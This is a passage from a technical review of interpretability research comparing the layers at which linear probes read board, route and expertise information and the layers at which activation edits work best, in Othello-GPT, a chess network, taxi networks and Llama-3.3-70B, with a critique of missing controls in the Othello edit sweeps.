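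The study then tried a placebo direction for a broader pattern, in which a king is in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, whether or not there is a pin. An edit of the same size along this direction had a larger effect than the pin edit, even though the two directions were almost at right angles. Pin edits also rarely changed the network's recommended move. The change in the estimate is therefore poor evidence that the network uses pins as such to choose moves.

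Othello edits are less prone to this problem, because a placebo direction that changes many predictions would usually raise the legal-move error. A suitable placebo for "C4 is mine" could be the direction for a neighbouring tile, or the one for "the player played C4", which often coincides with "mine" but does not change when the disc is flipped.

### Whether reading or editing peaks first

If edits in Othello-GPT's middle layers work best because of how transformers build and use a representation, other networks should show a similar pattern. The table lists the layers where each representation was easiest to read and where edits had the most effect, using each paper's own layer numbering.

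| Network and information | Layers | Easiest to read at | Edits most effective at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, pieces on the board | 12 | 7 and 8 | 3 to 7 |
| Taxi, intersection (1,600-number stream) | 48 | 18 | 11 |
| Taxi, intersection (384-number stream) | 48 | 40 | 31 |
| Taxi, intersection (384 numbers, different training objective) | 48 | 36 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, partner's expertise | 80 | 8 | 36 and later |

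The chess network is most like Othello-GPT. Its probe accuracy rises from 82% at layer 1 to 95% at layers 6 to 8, and is 94% at layer 12. Edits at layer 1 do very little. They have a substantial effect from layer 3, where the probe is only 90% accurate, and become less effective after layer 7. Davis and colleagues give much the same explanation as the Othello results suggest, which is that early edits come before the network has computed the board state and late edits come after it has used it.

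Part of the late decline could still come from weaker edits. They set the length of each edit to half the length of the stream after normalisation. Before any learned weights are applied, normalisation gives every stream of 768 numbers a length of about 28, so the edits are about 14 long at every layer. If the stream grows with depth before normalisation, the later edits are weaker relative to it. They report the random control only for all layers together, so it doesn't show how sensitive each layer is to a change of that size.

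In all three taxi networks in the table, edits work best seven to nine layers before the layer where probes are most accurate. Beckmann and colleagues also trained two networks on more direct routes, and these showed the reverse order. But the best probes in those two networks identified few intersections reliably, and edits usually worked for only 15% to 17% of intersections, so the position of the peak means little there. The pin study also found that probes and edits peaked at different layers, in both the large network and one with 9 million parameters.

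The language-model result is the opposite. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning research, between characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. The characters never stated their credentials. At layer 8, a probe classified the partner's expertise into one of four levels with 79% accuracy. By layer 40, accuracy had fallen to near chance (25%).

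They then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise. At the point where the model was about to write its next turn, they added the difference between the two streams at one layer. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}.$$

$p$ is the probability the probe gives to the expertise level in the source conversation. $E$ is 0 if the change has no effect on the last layer and 1 if it makes the last layer resemble the source. $E$ was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. There was no similar rise in $E$ with a random vector of the same length.

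This measure makes it hard to see any decline at late layers. Adding the whole difference turns the target's stream at that position into the source's stream. At the last layer, $E$ must therefore be 1, and the fewer blocks remain after an edit, the less $E$ can fall below 1. An Othello edit at layer 8 would also be a complete success if the layer-8 probe scored it, although the model's legal-move predictions would hardly change. The small effect at layer 8 of Llama fits the failures of early-layer Othello edits, because many blocks follow and the earlier positions still contain the original conversation.

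The last-layer probe is also a poor measure of expertise, since probes that deep in the network are barely better than chance on new conversations. $E$ shows that the injected difference reaches the end of the network, but that difference includes everything that distinguishes the two conversations besides expertise. The evidence about the model's output is mixed. Late changes replaced about one in three of its five most probable next tokens, but Okamoto and Sarti also computed a divergence of only about $10^{-8}$ between the output distributions, which is hard to reconcile with that many replacements. They left the divergence out of their main analysis.

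The two curves still differ, because the board can be read from Othello-GPT more and more accurately until near the last layer, while a linear probe can no longer read the partner's expertise after the middle of Llama. But the claim that Llama uses this information only later has weaker support than the findings from the games, where researchers scored edits by the moves the network predicted.

### Controls missing from the Othello sweeps

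The layer sweeps by Li and colleagues in 2022 and Hazineh and colleagues in 2023 lacked three controls that would help show whether an edit failed because it was a bad edit or because the model doesn't use the board representation at that layer.

The edits were not compared with random changes of equal size. Random changes could hardly have produced the successes, but the comparison would help explain the early layers, where adding edits made Li and colleagues' results worse. If random changes of the same size did as much damage, the edits there were probably too large. If they did no damage, the problem was something about the probe's direction. For the late layers, a better comparison would be a direction that is known to work, such as the unembedding's vector for one move. If adding that vector at layer 7 changed the ranking of the moves and a board edit of the same size did not, the board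 edit didn't fail because it was too small.

They also did not match the strength of the edits across layers. Both methods adjust the stream until a probe gives a chosen reading, and how far the stream has to move can differ between layers. Matching matters most at layer 7, where one block still follows and a larger edit might have had an effect. At layer 8, an edit of any strength would still be subject to the limits of the unembedding.

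Finally, both sweeps edited only the last position. Leakage from the unedited positions could therefore have caused Li and colleagues' edits to fail, though this does not apply to the paired games of Hazineh and colleagues. Editing every position is not necessarily a cleaner test, because the board changes from move to move. Turning C4 black at a position before anyone has played on that square would also create a contradiction.

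Researchers could test layer 7 directly by training the edit itself, as DAS does. For each tile, they would search for the direction whose reversal at layer 7 best produces the legal moves of the edited board, then test it on new games. A direction that only raises or lowers the scores of certain moves should fail on many of these games. If the search succeeded at layer 5 but failed at layer 7, a badly chosen probe direction would no longer plausibly explain why edits fail at layer 7.
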